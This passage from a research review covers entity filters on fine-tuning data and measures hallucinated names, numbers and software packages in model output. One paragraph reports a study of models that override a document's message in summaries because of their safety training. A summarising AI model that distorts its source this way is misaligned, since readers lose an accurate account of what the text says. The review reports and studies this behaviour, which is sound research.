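These filters and a check on the explanations cut the data from 52,000 examples to 28,000. The table shows the detector's average F1 score on 12 test sets and the standard deviation of those scores, which is low if the detector works about equally well on every set.

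| Filters used | Average F1 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 86.4 | 4.6 |
| All except variety | 85.0 | 6.4 |
| All except correct labels | 83.5 | 5.3 |
| None | 81.2 | 6.7 |

The variety filter added only 1.4 points to the average but made the results much more even. Without it, the detector's results were almost as uneven as with no filtering. But this filter can only select from the examples that the other filters have left, so it can't restore a difficult kind of case that they have removed completely.

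Entity filters have a similar bias, since a target with no named entities always passes. One remedy, suggested by Si and colleagues' approach, is to group the training examples by subject and number of entities before filtering, and keep some from every group. If almost nothing in a group passes, one would have to repair targets rather than delete them.

### Recent work on tasks with an input

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to isolate the effect of an entity filter on a large language model, for instance by comparing training on the filtered data with training on a random subset of the same size.

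The closest result comes from retrieval-based answering, where the model receives documents along with a question. According to Becker and colleagues, Thulke and others found in 2025 that removing training answers unfaithful to the retrieved text made a model's answers more faithful. The filtering was based on faithfulness in general, so the result doesn't show how much checking names alone would help.

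Some developers use entity filters as a routine step. *The impact of fine tuning in LLaMA on hallucinations* (2025) describes training a model to extract names and other details from legal documents. People searched each passage for the entities in its label and discarded the example if they were missing. The output in this task should contain only what the passage contains, so there is little reason to keep such an example.

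Other researchers put unsupported names into training data on purpose, as examples of what to avoid. In *TrueBrief*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) used spaCy to find the names in good summaries and a language model to replace them with false ones. They then trained models to prefer the original summaries to the altered ones. A model with 0.5 billion parameters scored 0.77 for faithfulness after this training, compared with 0.73 after ordinary fine-tuning. The two methods scored the same for models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and the largest model already scored 0.95 before any fine-tuning.

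When the altered summaries contained only false names, the small model scored 0.71, slightly below ordinary fine-tuning. It scored 0.77 when they also contained a sentence with other unsupported information. These differences are small, but they fit the earlier evidence that names are only part of the problem.

A model may also follow its memory when a document gives a different answer. *Faithfulness-QA* (2026) provides 99,000 training examples meant to discourage this. In each one, a program has replaced the name that answers the question with another of the same type throughout the passage, so the model can answer correctly only by reading the passage. The program doesn't change pronouns, so a passage may call someone "he" after a woman's name has replaced a man's.

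Unfaithful summaries can also come from training data unrelated to summarising. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) studies models that override a document's message because of their alignment training, which teaches them to be helpful and safe. Leaving out the safety examples made the models more faithful overall, mainly on texts about safety topics, but also much less aligned. An entity filter on the summaries could not remove this cause. A more targeted remedy is to retrain the model on 1,119 pairs that favoured faithful summaries of opposing views, which made it faithful in 83% to 92% of cases, depending on the topic.

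### How often models invent names and numbers

Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025), in *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, introduced HalluEntity, a set of 157 biographies written by an early version of ChatGPT. They divided the text into 18,785 short units and labelled each as correct or hallucinated. They call every unit an entity, even "strategic thinking". About 15% of the units were hallucinated, or about 18 per biography. The next table gives the rates for individual words.

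| Type of word | Share of all words | Share hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| Proper nouns | 18.3% | 30.9% |
| Numbers | 4.4% | 36.2% |
| Common nouns | 17.5% | 33.6% |
| Adjectives | 7.1% | 28.9% |

Names and numbers were wrong unusually often, which supports checking them first. But common nouns and adjectives together accounted for slightly more of the hallucinated words than names and numbers did, and an entity check would miss them. People's names were wrong only 13.4% of the time, probably because the prompt already supplied the name of the biography's subject. Errors became more common later in a sentence, rising from 9% in the first six words to 36% in the last six.

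More recent figures cover the names of software packages, which a program can check against a public list. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested five models and found that between 3.6% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 5.0% (GPT-5.4-mini) of the packages they mentioned did not exist. The best rate had not improved since a similar 2024 study, where it was also 3.6%. However, several of the five models are small or inexpensive, and the strongest models available may do better.

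These models were writing from memory, so the figures don't apply to summaries. Recent evidence on summaries is scattered. The hallucination rate depends heavily on the documents and the definition, ranging from about 6% of sentences in Ding and colleagues' study to about a third of the facts in discharge summaries written by language models. In *Faithful by Design* (2026), one annotator scored 51 summaries of clinical trials by three language models on a scale from 1 (clearly unfaithful) to 3 (fully faithful). The average was 2.73 for handling statistics but 1.55 for unsupported claims, the lowest of the six scores. All three models regularly added claims that the annotator could not trace to the trial record.
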